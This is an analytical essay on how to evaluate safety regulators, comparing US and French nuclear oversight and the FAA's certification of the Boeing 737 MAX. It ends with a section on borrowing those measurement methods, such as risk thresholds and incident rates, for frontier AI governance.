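Peer reviewers know the work, so someone who has run a control room can tell whether a crew is following a procedure or only reciting it, and a senior regulator can recognise a colleague's excuses. People are also more likely to admit mistakes to a reviewer who won't publish them. Many of the faults that INPO's teams discuss with plant managers might never reach a public report.

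But reviewers from the same profession may share its blind spots. Anyone who half believed that a severe accident was unthinkable would have found it hard to notice that belief in a regulator. Reviewers also share interests with the people they review. A regulator who criticises a foreign colleague may be the subject of the next mission, and the IAEA has to stay on good terms with the governments that invite it. The Kurokawa Commission faulted NISA for belonging to a ministry that promoted nuclear power, but the IAEA's own mandate includes promoting the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

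INPO's members have stronger reasons to be tough on one another, because they would all suffer from an accident at any member's plant. But they would also suffer from bad publicity about one another's plants, so they have an interest in keeping the faults they find private. This arrangement may work well for correcting faults, but it gives outsiders little basis for judging whether the system works.

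Outside auditors such as GAO have less at stake in the industry's reputation. GAO, for example, published the large differences it found among the NRC's regional offices. But outside auditors also know less about the work and may have to rely on the regulator's own officials to explain what they find, as GAO partly did in that review.

A government could combine audits and peer reviews by adding outside auditors to a team of experienced regulators. The auditors, not the regulator under review, would choose which past decisions to examine, including some in which that regulator had known of a hazard and required no action. The experienced regulators would judge whether each decision was sound. If the team also published its recommendations with a deadline for each, people without technical expertise could see which ones the regulator had ignored.

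## Case comparisons of US and French nuclear regulation

Historians, political scientists and economists have compared regulators in different countries, often the United States and France, rather than comparing a regulator with a written standard as auditors do. Both countries have large fleets of pressurised-water reactors based on American designs, but they have regulated them very differently.

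### How a structured comparison works

A researcher with only a few cases needs a reason for choosing them. One approach is to pick countries that are alike except in the feature under study, which leaves fewer other explanations for any difference in results. Another is to pick countries that differ in many ways but have had the same result, and look for something they share. The United States and France could suit either approach. Their reactors are similar, their regulation differs, and neither has had a core melt since March 1980.

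The researcher then asks the same fixed list of questions about every country. Without that list, the researcher can easily credit the American record to detailed rules and the French record to standardized reactors without checking either explanation against the other country.

Finally, the researcher traces how particular rules worked. If a rule changed what a company did, the change should have come after the rule, and the company's records should mention the rule as a reason. Companies the rule didn't cover should not all have made the same change at the same time.

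Six questions are enough to bring out the main contrasts:

| Question | United States | France |
|---|---|---|
| Is the regulator independent? | Independent commission, created in 1974 | Ministry office from 1973, independent authority since 2006 |
| How does it set requirements? | Mostly detailed written rules | Mostly negotiation among experts until the 2000s |
| How open is it? | Public rule-making and hearings | Largely closed at first, much more open since 2006 |
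| How standard are the reactors? | About 80 designs among 94 reactors | A few standard series |
| How many companies run them? | 21 parent companies | One, EDF |
| What followed Fukushima? | Portable equipment at every plant and two depots | An emergency force, hardened equipment and a national plan |

### Independence in law and in practice

Bredimas and Nuttall judged the French regulator, ASN, to be constitutionally weaker than the NRC even after the 2006 reform, which left licensing to the government and gave ASN no power to prosecute operators. ASN also reported to the government, whereas the NRC answers to Congress.

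The regulators' behaviour doesn't fit this ranking neatly. In 1996 the American press reported that the Millstone plant in Connecticut had broken the terms of its approved design. The NRC tightened its enforcement, many reactors stayed shut for long periods, and the industry complained to Congress. *Survey on Nuclear Capacity Factor and Related Troubles* (2020), a Japanese-led study for the Asian research institute ERIA, reports that an influential lawmaker told the NRC's chair that Congress would halve the agency's budget unless it improved. The NRC's legal independence had not protected it from this pressure. It introduced its present oversight system in 2000.

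In France, the head of ASN sometimes publicised safety problems to put pressure on EDF. In autumn 2016, suspected defects in reactor parts led to the shutdown of 21 of the country's 58 reactors for checks (Mangeon and Pallez, 2018, *Supplely regulating nuclear risks*). ASN oversaw this very costly precaution even though it had weaker legal powers than the US regulator.

Judging a safety regime by a checklist of institutions can also mislead. A few years before the Fukushima accident, Bredimas and Nuttall suggested that other countries explore Japan's system, in which a second commission reviewed the regulator's decisions. They suggested it partly to reassure the public and had not tested its effect on safety. This review did not make the regulator act on the tsunami danger it knew about.

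### Written rules and the "technical dialogue"

The economist François Lévêque calls the French approach the opposite of the American one. His *La sûreté nucléaire* (2013) reports that the United States had fewer than ten nuclear safety regulations, guides and position papers in the early 1970s and nearly 150 by the end of the decade. Many of them specified the equipment a plant must have, not the result it must achieve. Economists usually prefer rules that specify the result, because a company knows its own plant and can look for the cheapest way to achieve it. But compliance with equipment rules is easier to check, since a regulator can measure the thickness of a wall more easily than the probability of an accident.

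Lévêque's main example is fire protection. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to foam around the electrical cables. The fire disabled many safety systems, and the plant narrowly avoided a core melt. In 1980 the NRC ordered companies to keep main and backup cables six metres apart, or to protect them with extinguishers or barriers that could resist fire for three hours.

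The companies considered the fire protection requirements excessive. One sued in 1982 and lost, and others complied only partly or not at all. In 2004 the NRC offered an alternative that let companies use fire simulations and risk models to decide where protection mattered most. Nearly fifty reactors still did not comply in 2010, and when Lévêque wrote, the latest deadline was 2016.

Lévêque concludes that detailed technical rules are a dead end, but he admits that he lacks the engineering knowledge to say whether the 1980 rule was reasonable. If it was, the delay is better evidence of weak enforcement than of a flaw in detailed rules, and weak enforcement would have undermined a more flexible rule as well.

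Mangeon and Pallez studied how France set its requirements, using about 300 archive documents from 1960 to 1985 and a few interviews. Mangeon worked at IRSN, the regulator's technical institute. French engineers called their method the "technical dialogue", and foreign observers called it "French cooking". EDF wrote a safety report on each plant, and a standing group of experts from the regulator, the ministries, the public institutes and the industry discussed it until they agreed. Many of the experts had trained at the same schools and known one another for years.

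In July 1977 the French minister of industry told EDF that a reactor's chance of causing unacceptable consequences should not exceed one in a million a year. EDF replied in October that the recommendation was not well founded and was premature in any case. In March 1978 the minister wrote that the figures were only orders of magnitude, which turned the limit into a guide.

EDF and the CEA, the state atomic energy commission, drafted the "fundamental safety rules" because the French regulator had few staff and little technical expertise. France had about thirty of these rules by the mid-1980s, whereas the NRC had published nearly a hundred guides by the end of the 1970s.

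Mangeon and Pallez attribute this flexibility partly to the government's hurry to build. French plants took about six years to complete, compared with ten in the United States. The government probably also wanted to give opponents of nuclear power fewer legal rules to use in court. Exports, however, created pressure for written rules. When the South African utility Eskom was choosing a supplier for two reactors, it criticised the French bid for relying on weak national regulations. The French group still won the contract, but EDF and the manufacturer Framatome then began to write down their design and construction practices.

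The difference between the US and French systems also depends on what researchers count. Bredimas and Nuttall counted laws and decrees and put France among the countries with the most nuclear legislation, while Mangeon and Pallez counted technical safety rules and found few in France. Both findings can hold because a country can have many decrees about procedure and still settle engineering questions by negotiation.

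US and French nuclear regulation have become more alike since 1980, so a comparison of the two countries in that year can't be used to judge them today. The NRC moved towards rules based on risk and performance, while ASN used its powers under the 2006 law to issue binding requirements. Mangeon and Pallez point out that Lévêque's account misses this recent change in France. They describe the present French system as a possible hybrid, because it keeps the standing group of experts and the ten-yearly reviews.

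### What the public can see

The ministers' letters of the 1970s did not appear in the official journal. ASN later published its decisions, guides and the letters it sent to plants after inspections, as well as IRSN's advice, so outsiders can now check far more of the regulator's work.

Publishing more information doesn't always make a regulator easier to challenge. *From Secrecy to Public Containment*, a study of French media coverage and nuclear organisations, compares how France handled Chernobyl and Fukushima. Officials were secretive about Chernobyl, which led people to contest the nuclear institutions. After Fukushima they published a great deal, but the study still found forms of opacity that limited the accident's effect on those institutions. Counting the documents released would not detect this opacity.

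### Two responses to Fukushima

After the Fukushima accident, the US and French regimes faced the same problem at the same time, and *“Worst Cases” Reimagined in a Post-COVID Context* (Saraç-Lesavre and Schmid, 2021) compares their responses. American companies designed a programme called FLEX, which placed portable pumps, generators and batteries at several points around each plant and at depots in Memphis and Phoenix. Crews could connect this equipment if a plant lost power and cooling.

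EDF created an emergency force, the FARN, which can reach a damaged plant within 24 hours. It could intervene from 2012 and was fully operational by 2016. In January 2014, ASN set further requirements for a "hardened safety core", equipment meant to keep working through extreme events. The French government adopted its first national plan for a major nuclear accident that year.

Saraç-Lesavre and Schmid argue that the American industry took control by presenting more hardware as the answer, and set up FLEX before the NRC had guidelines for such a programme. ERIA's *Survey on Reasonable Regulation, Communication, and Continuous Improvement* (2020) describes the same events as a success. In its account, the NRC considered stricter measures, then listened to the industry, weighed costs against benefits and let plants adapt FLEX to their circumstances.

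The two accounts agree that the industry had a large influence on FLEX but disagree about whether that was good. Neither has evidence on how much FLEX reduced the risk. FLEX was partly mandatory. In March 2012 the NRC ordered every plant to have a strategy for coping with such an event, but it left much of the solution to the companies. ASN, meanwhile, issued binding requirements to EDF, even though American regulation is supposedly the more rigid of the two.

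Reactor design may explain part of the difference in the responses. Burns (2012) notes in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* that the damaged reactors were General Electric boiling-water reactors, similar to some in the United States. France has no reactors of that type. American companies therefore had a more direct reason to look for weaknesses in particular equipment, whatever their regulator's style.

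Researchers also disagree about how much Fukushima changed French regulation. Mangeon and Pallez call it a turning point, after which ASN made more use of binding, public decisions. Tillement and Borraz found no profound shift. To explain this, they point to the close relations between EDF and its regulators, and to the institutions built after Chernobyl, which already had procedures for absorbing an accident. Observers of France's national emergency exercises also saw little change in how the authorities planned or ran them, apart from the creation of the FARN. Both accounts could be right, because the laws may have changed faster than the working relationships between EDF and its regulators.

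In *Production of Limited Commensurability in Crises*, the sociologist Valerie Arnhold (2026) studied how this absorption happened, using documents, interviews and observation of French safety experts at work. The experts related some features of the accident to scales they already used to assess plants, and excluded other hypotheses, methods and data. The height of a flood, for example, would fit such a scale easily, but a regulator's reluctance to confront a company would not. In *Normalisation of nuclear accidents after the Cold War*, Arnhold traces a longer change, in which experts came to regard accidents as a manageable part of running reactors.

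If Arnhold is right, a long list of improvements after an accident can overstate how much a regime has learned. But the research doesn't show that the excluded questions would have led to safer plants. Using familiar scales is also practical because an engineer can use a flood height to design a higher wall.

The European Union's "stress tests" came close to providing a common measure. They examined how well each plant would withstand extreme events, however unlikely. According to Saraç-Lesavre and Schmid, the European Commission wanted the original data so it could rank reactors and name those that failed. Member states refused to give up that authority and agreed to review one another's results instead. A ranking would have let evaluators compare France with its neighbours on the same test, but not with the United States.

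### Electricity output as a measure of regulation

ERIA also compared countries by capacity factor, the electricity a reactor produces as a share of what it could produce running at full power all year. American reactors were below the world average in the 1980s and about ten percentage points above it in the 2000s. French reactors stayed close to the average. ERIA linked the American improvement partly to the use of risk models and the oversight system introduced in 2000, and concluded that communication between regulators and operators was crucial.

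The choice of countries weakens this conclusion. ERIA studied five major nuclear countries and added Bulgaria, Finland, Slovakia and Sweden because their capacity factors had recently been high. Choosing countries for their success can show what successful countries have in common, but not whether unsuccessful ones have it too. ERIA also interviewed people who had worked for regulators, operators, international bodies and consultancies, but the interview chapter doesn't include the number of interviewees. Many of the chapter's recommendations, such as asking parliament to restrain an unreasonable regulator, match what operators would want.

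Other explanations for the rise in American capacity factors include the sale of reactors to independent companies, which Davis and Wolfram credited with raising output. French reactors supply about 70% of the country's electricity, so EDF has to reduce their output when demand is low. When three speakers were asked about regulation and capacity factors at a conference reported by JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, all three said that capacity factors were up to operators and had nothing to do with regulators.

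That probably goes too far, since a regulator can shut a plant, but it is a good reason not to treat output as a measure of regulation, let alone safety. The French shutdowns of 2016 reduced output and may have made the reactors safer. ERIA reported finding no case in France where trouble at one plant had stopped others and affected national output, which is hard to reconcile with the shutdown of 21 reactors.

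### Why the comparison has no winner

France has only one nuclear operator, EDF, so there is no way to separate the effect of the regulator, ASN, from the company's. If French plants are very safe, that may be because ASN is strict or because EDF is well managed, and the safety record would look the same in either case.

EDF has run Britain's nuclear power stations since 2009, so a researcher could compare the same owner under the French and British regulators. The comparison is limited because only one British station, Sizewell B, has a pressurised-water reactor like those in France.

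The countries also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one difference. If each of the six questions in the table had only two possible answers, there would be 64 combinations, and the United States and France provide two of them. Some of the differences also cause others. A regulator facing many companies and designs needs written rules that apply to all, while a regulator with one company and a few standard designs can settle more by discussion. The style of regulation is partly a result of the industry's structure, so a researcher can't treat it as a separate cause of safety. The basic facts also need checking. Mangeon and Pallez put the number of American operators in 1980 at a dozen, which must be too low, because Lévêque counted more than 25 in 2013, after years of mergers.

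Comparing similar plants would remove some of these differences. The designers of EDF's Fessenheim plant used Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania as their reference, and EDF and the French authorities agreed to apply the NRC's regulations at Fessenheim. Researchers could compare the two plants' unplanned shutdowns, generator failures and later modifications over four decades. They would still be comparing two companies as well as two regulators, but differences in basic design would matter much less.

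### Event reports that count different things

Counts of safety events don't solve the problem, because countries have different reporting rules. French managers declared about 17 events a year per reactor between 1997 and 2015, whereas American companies filed fewer than two reports per reactor in 2024. This difference doesn't mean that French reactors are ten times as dangerous, because the French figure includes many small departures from operating rules, and a regulator that wants to learn from minor faults will ask for more reports.

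The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale runs from 0, for a deviation of no safety significance, to 7, for a major accident. Experts devised it after Chernobyl to tell the public quickly how serious an event is, and the IAEA advises against using it to compare countries' safety. Each country rates its own events, and countries differ in which minor ones they rate and publish. Events rated 4 or more are harder to miss, but there are very few of them.

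### Saint-Laurent and Three Mile Island

The most serious accidents are also hard to compare. Fuel melted twice at the French plant of Saint-Laurent, about 50 kilograms of uranium in 1969 and about 20 kilograms in 1980. Both accidents are rated 4 on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island is rated 5, and about half the core melted, or tens of tonnes of fuel.

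Counting these three accidents gives France two and the United States one, but the American accident destroyed hundreds of times as much fuel. The count also changes easily. Including Fermi 1, an experimental power reactor near Detroit where some fuel melted in 1966, makes it two each.

None of these accidents helps much in judging the present regimes. The Saint-Laurent reactors were gas-cooled, a type France no longer runs, and the first accident happened before France had a nuclear safety office. Fermi 1's accident came eight years before Congress created the NRC. ASN was an independent authority for 18 years, during which about 58 reactors accumulated some 1,050 reactor-years without core damage. By the rule of three, this shows only that the rate of core damage was probably below one per 350 reactor-years. Lévêque calls both regimes good models despite their faults. The accident record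 is consistent with that view, but also with one regime being several times safer than the other.

### What a few cases can establish

Defenders of case studies can reply that the studies were never meant to estimate an accident rate. A single well-documented case can show how a safeguard works or fails. It can also refute a general claim. The history of the American fire rule disproves the idea that a detailed, legally binding rule ensures compliance. ERIA's interviews provide a French counterexample to the idea that a regulator that negotiates with operators can't impose anything on them. After Three Mile Island, the French regulator required devices to prevent hydrogen explosions at every existing plant. The operators objected that their latest containment buildings were already strong enough, but eventually gave in.

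The fire rule suggests setting a deadline that the regulator is willing to enforce, and the French letters of 1977 and 1978 suggest publishing a proposed limit before the company can weaken it in private. Neither case shows how often such failures happen, so someone designing a regime would still need to look for the same weakness elsewhere.

Tracing a decision also requires records that companies and regulators usually keep private. Lévêque describes meetings that Japan's regulator and the electricity companies began holding in 2007, after that year's international review of Japan, to discuss rules on severe accidents. The companies wanted to avoid improvements that would interrupt production, requirements that would close reactors, and anything that might hurt them in court. The regulator's head shared their worries about lawsuits and output, and wanted to settle the matter with them before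 any formal committee met. The meetings had produced nothing by the time of the Fukushima accident, and the public learned of them only through the inquiry that followed.

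## Accident inquiries and the certification of Boeing aircraft

After a serious accident, an official inquiry can often obtain the private records that researchers lack. Investigators list the safeguards that should have stopped the failure, such as the designers' analysis, the regulator's review and the pilots' training. For each one, they use documents and testimony to work out what people knew at the time and why they didn't act on it.

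When a second Boeing 737 MAX airliner crashed in March 2019, the fleet had made roughly half a million flights. The worldwide average was one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). At that rate, the chance of two or more crashes in that many flights was 1% to 2%. The crash count suggested that something was wrong, but it took an inquiry to establish whether the fault lay in the design, the maintenance or the pilots' training, and how the FAA had come to approve the aircraft.

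The FAA commissioned the Technical Review, which had an independent chair and 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities. The members examined how the FAA had certified the flight controls, but not whether the aircraft should return to service. They met for only four weeks in total and did not have to agree on their recommendations.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) drew on much more evidence, including about 600,000 pages of records, two dozen official interviews and information from whistleblowers. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it. The inspector general of the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA, also published several reports, among them *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (February 2021).

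### What Boeing told the FAA

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. The MAX's engines were larger than those of the previous 737 and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail. The MAX had two sensors to measure the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

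Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. The discount would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million, depending on how many aircraft Southwest bought.

The House committee found that people at Boeing repeatedly had important information that did not reach the FAA. Several of these cases involved delegates, the Boeing employees who carried out checks on the FAA's behalf.

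| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that anyone told the FAA |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to limit certification and training; a delegate agreed | No evidence that the delegate told the FAA |
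| March 2016 | Managers approved a stronger MCAS that also worked at low speed | FAA officials agreed within hours to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, unaware of the change |
| June 2016 | A delegate raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings | The delegate did not tell the FAA |
| August 2017 | Boeing reported to a supplier that the warning for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft; a delegate agreed to wait until 2020 for a fix | The delegate did not tell the FAA |

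The simulator result mattered because Boeing was relying on pilots to correct a mistaken activation quickly. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react, and Boeing used this as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, and could move it more than twice as far in ten. The Technical Review found no study to support the four-second figure, and cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected a fault.

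Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis after making MCAS stronger. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the change, told the House committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had struggled with it. He had relied on the advice of engineers who did not report to him.

The Technical Review also questioned Boeing's reliability calculation. An MCAS failure classed as hazardous could have a probability of at most 1 in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by 1 in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in an unusual part of its flight envelope. The system itself could therefore have a failure probability as high as 1 in 10,000 and still meet the limit. In the reviewers' view, the FAA had intended the 1-in-1,000 figure for choosing test flights, not for reliability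 calculations.

### Which checks the FAA delegated

The FAA initially let Boeing's delegates accept about 40% of the certification plans for the MAX, and it handed over more as the project went on. It first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own engineers, then delegated those too. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation. The FAA office overseeing them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and could assign only two technical staff to each of Boeing's aircraft programmes.

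The reviewers thought delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed closely involved. On the MAX, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for it. Boeing had spread its description of the system over several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737, and its safety analysis arrived too late to influence the design. The reviewers believed FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

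Boeing's procedures also discouraged delegates from going straight to the FAA by requiring them to try to settle problems within the company first. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the delegates who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The inquiries differed on whether anyone had broken the rules. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the inspector general found Boeing and the FAA had followed established processes, but that the FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in existing models. The Technical Review questioned whether the aircraft met several design rules. The House committee saw the crashes of a supposedly compliant aircraft as evidence that the system itself was flawed. Whether the rules were broken or had gaps affects whether reform should focus on enforcing them better or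 writing new ones.

The FAA agreed with all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but the audit concluded that "much work remains" (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*).

### Two crashes in five months

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a faulty sensor that a mechanic had just installed. MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this step in the maintenance log.

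The next day a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for an uncontrolled stabiliser. In December, an FAA analysis estimated that the fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight leaving Addis Ababa. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people and bringing the total for the two crashes to 346.

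Some of the failed safeguards were outside Boeing's control. A Florida workshop had rebuilt the Lion Air sensor, and the FAA later revoked the workshop's certificate, partly for inadequate records. The Lion Air mechanic supplied photographs as proof of the installation, but investigators found they showed a different aircraft. Investigators can establish that each of these failures contributed to the crash, but not how much of the blame belongs to the regulator.

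### Several authorities, one aircraft

China grounded the MAX on 11 March, the day after the second crash. The European Union followed on 12 March and Canada on 13 March, and the FAA grounded it later that day. China and the EU acted as a precaution, while Canada and the United States cited satellite data that linked the two flights. The FAA may have waited because it wanted stronger evidence, though the delay could also suggest that it was protecting Boeing.

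The inspector general later found that the FAA's steps after the crashes followed its usual process for assessing risk, according to HSToday. The finding leaves open whether that process was cautious enough, especially as the FAA had its own estimate of further crashes.

Several authorities then examined the same aircraft before letting it fly again, which gives an unusually direct comparison of regulators. They agreed on the main faults. The FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review. Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each event. The authorities differed on some other points:

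| Authority | Approved the return | Notable demands |
|---|---|---|
| United States | November 2020 | New software, changes to wiring and simulator training |
| Canada | January 2021 | Also let pilots turn off a false stall warning, and required extra training |
| European Union | January 2021 | Also let pilots turn off the warning; temporarily barred use of the autopilot for some high-precision landings; obtained Boeing's commitment to further protection against sensor faults |
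| China | December 2021 | Wanted clear findings from the crash investigations before approving the aircraft |

The stall warning shakes the pilots' control column, and a faulty sensor can keep it shaking for the rest of the flight. Canada and the EU thought pilots should be able to stop it by pulling a circuit breaker. The FAA did not include that step in its procedure. The regulators disagreed partly about whether a continuous false alarm is more dangerous than asking a busy crew to disable a warning.

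These differences were modest, but the reviews were not fully independent, because the authorities relied largely on Boeing's data and already knew from the crashes where to look. The EU's regulator had accepted the MAX in 2017 without discovering the danger MCAS posed. China's trade dispute with the United States may also have affected its timing. A better comparison of regulators would examine the questions each asks about a new aircraft before anything has gone wrong.

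### Capture or dependence on expertise

The House committee blamed the FAA's weak oversight on regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate the agency that regulates it. In *Watching the Watchmaker*, Downer (2009) had already given a different explanation of why the FAA delegates so much.

Downer argues that rules can't settle every technical question, so engineers have to judge whether an unusual design complies. They learn to do this by working closely with the technology, and the FAA could not acquire that experience simply by hiring more staff. In 1989, a review found that the FAA had delegated practically all the certification of the 747-400's flight management system because its staff did not know the system well enough. By 1993, GAO estimated that the FAA was delegating 90% to 95% of its certification work.

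A regulator in this position can still judge the people doing the work. FAA staff talk to engineers throughout a project and learn who is competent, honest and respected by colleagues. Downer calls this "second-order" regulation. Downer acknowledges that an engineer who helped design a system may not be its most impartial judge. Manufacturers also face strong commercial pressure. But Downer considers these objections largely moot because delegation has few practical alternatives.

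The evidence supports parts of both explanations. FAA managers overruled their own specialists about lightning protection on the Boeing 787, as one would expect from a captured agency. In a 2020 draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 43% thought it delegated too much. With MCAS, however, FAA specialists mostly lacked the information they needed to object, which fits Downer's account better.

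But the missing information about MCAS did not require years of experience to understand. One page explaining that the system relied on a single sensor, could activate repeatedly and had caught a test pilot off guard would have alarmed any competent engineer. Dependence on industry expertise doesn't explain why the FAA never received such a page. Boeing's silence, a shortage of FAA staff and deference to the company are better explanations, though one case can't show how much each contributed.

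The FAA was also in a weak position to judge the delegates themselves. It chose them individually in the arrangement Downer described, but under the company-wide scheme used for the MAX, Boeing chose them until Congress passed a law in December 2020 requiring FAA approval. The FAA did interview delegates and tell Boeing to correct the undue pressure it found, so it had some warning. It could also run its own anonymous survey of delegates every year and investigate when more of them report pressure.

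### The door plug and Boeing's safety culture

In January 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, partly because the seats beside the panel were empty. The NTSB found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened it so that others could repair rivets, then closed it without replacing the bolts. They had not made the required record of opening it, so inspectors did not know to check the plug.

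In its 2025 report on the door plug, the NTSB blamed Boeing for not giving factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also found that the FAA's inspections and audits had failed to make Boeing correct repeated problems with its process for removing parts. The FAA had therefore missed serious weaknesses in Boeing's production as well as in the design of MCAS.

In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer treated the accident as a sign of a declining engineering culture. Airliners became so reliable because engineers removed the obvious faults long ago and learned from the obscure ones, so an obvious fault such as an unsecured panel is more worrying than an obscure one. Downer also warned against drawing large conclusions from small samples, but later inspections reportedly found badly bolted panels on other aircraft, which makes a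 single worker's slip a less likely explanation.

An expert panel that Congress ordered after the MAX crashes provided broader evidence about Boeing's culture. It began work in 2023, so the door-plug accident had not prompted its questions. In February 2024, after more than 250 interviews, the panel reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety. Boeing had reorganised the management of its delegates to make retaliation against them harder, but the panel found that managers could still retaliate. The panel did not estimate how much these weaknesses increased the risk of an accident.

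The FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month in response to the door-plug accident. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the limit had risen to 47 by the summer of 2026, when the FAA restored Boeing's authority over final safety checks after months in which the two took weekly turns doing them.

### A home regulator for each manufacturer

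The FAA is Boeing's home regulator and EASA is Airbus's, so an evaluator can't separate each firm's performance from its regulator's. The same is true of EDF and the French regulator. Boeing's troubles therefore don't show that American certification is worse than European certification.

Each regulator also reviews the other manufacturer's aircraft, but Downer notes that the FAA leaves many of the checks on foreign-built airliners to foreign authorities. Reviews of domestic and foreign aircraft therefore differ in depth, which would partly affect how many objections each produces.

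The aviation authorities of Canada, Brazil and China review both Boeing and Airbus models. An evaluator could count the serious faults they find in each design after its home regulator has approved it. More faults in Boeing's aircraft would suggest that Boeing and the FAA together let more through, but would not show which of them was responsible. The Airbus A220 could help slightly to separate the firm's role from the regulator's, although one model would not be enough to judge a whole regime. Bombardier designed the A220 and Canada certified it before Airbus took over the programme in 2018, so an evaluator could look at how Airbus works with a different regulator.

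### Hindsight and aircraft that did not crash

As with the collision over the Potomac, the warnings look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. In 2016, MCAS was one of many changes to the aircraft. Suppose one page in 10,000 from an ordinary aircraft project contains a worrying remark about safety. A collection of 600,000 pages would then contain 60 such pages, even if the aircraft never crashed. An investigator who knows the outcome can easily pick out the few that concern the fatal fault.

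The House committee documented four instances in which delegates on the MAX failed to represent the FAA's interests. Nobody has published a similar count for the Boeing 777 or the Airbus A350, so we can't tell whether four is unusual. If such lapses are common on aircraft with excellent safety records, they are poor predictors of a crash, although they may still be worth correcting.

The Technical Review looked briefly at other companies and found that the FAA did not seem to widely delegate the acceptance of certification plans, so this part of its arrangement with Boeing was probably unusual. Boeing had built a military tanker whose version of MCAS compared two sensors, so the company knew how to make a safer one.

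A better comparison would require an inquiry into aircraft that had not crashed. Investigators could randomly select 20 safety-critical design changes from the MAX, excluding MCAS, and 20 from an airliner with a good record. They would remove the names of the aircraft and ask independent engineers whether the regulator had received the important information about each change. If there were serious gaps in the information for half of the MAX changes and a tenth of the others, the audit would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The inspector general could run this audit, but would need access to the manufacturer's internal records without waiting for another accident.

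## Accident counts, risk models, incident reports and indicators applied to frontier AI

Researchers have looked to nuclear power and aviation more often for ways to regulate frontier AI than for ways to measure whether the regulation works.

### What researchers have borrowed

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many concern the first atomic bombs, rivalry between states, or treaties and international agencies. A newer group concerns safety regulation within one country and draws on nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance. Its proposals include risk thresholds, a single oversight body and compulsory incident reports. One of these works recommends that developers decide in advance which events they will report.

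Hatz finds this newer group quite optimistic that AI regulation can build on proven methods. Some of the optimism may come from how Hatz selected the works, because each had to make recommendations for AI after studying a nuclear case. A study that found nothing in nuclear regulation worth copying might have been excluded.

Hatz also lists the common objections that AI is software, that it changes very fast and that private companies dominate its development. Hatz replies that the nuclear comparison can still provide useful concepts and warnings, and that only directly copying a policy requires the two fields to be closely alike. Copying a method of measurement has a similar requirement, because the method works only if AI meets the conditions that made it work for reactors or aircraft.

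*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report by Behrens and Özcan for the Centre for Future Generations, compares AI developers' policies as of October 2024 with risk limits in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In those four industries, governments decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies must show that they stay within it. AI developers set their own limits, and these differed between companies. Anthropic's policy committed it to halting development if a model could help a science student create a pathogen, while OpenAI's did not. Behrens and Özcan acknowledge that no other industry resembles AI in every important way, and that choosing an acceptable level of risk is partly a political judgement.

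They overstate how firm the nuclear limits are. They write that American operators must demonstrate a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, but the NRC adopted that figure only as a benchmark and declined to make such numbers a licensing requirement. An AI regulator that required proof of a numerical limit would be demanding something the NRC decided against.

### Accident counts without an agreed exposure

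Nuclear analysts count accidents per reactor-year and aviation analysts count them per flight, but AI has no agreed unit of exposure. An evaluator could use the number of developers, models, users or requests, or the hours worked by agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The choice can determine whether the incident rate rises or falls. For example, if incidents rise from 10 to 20 a year while the number of developers stays the same and agents' working hours increase fivefold, incidents per developer double but incidents per hour fall by 60%. The total matters more to the public, while the hourly rate is a better guide to whether the safeguards are improving.

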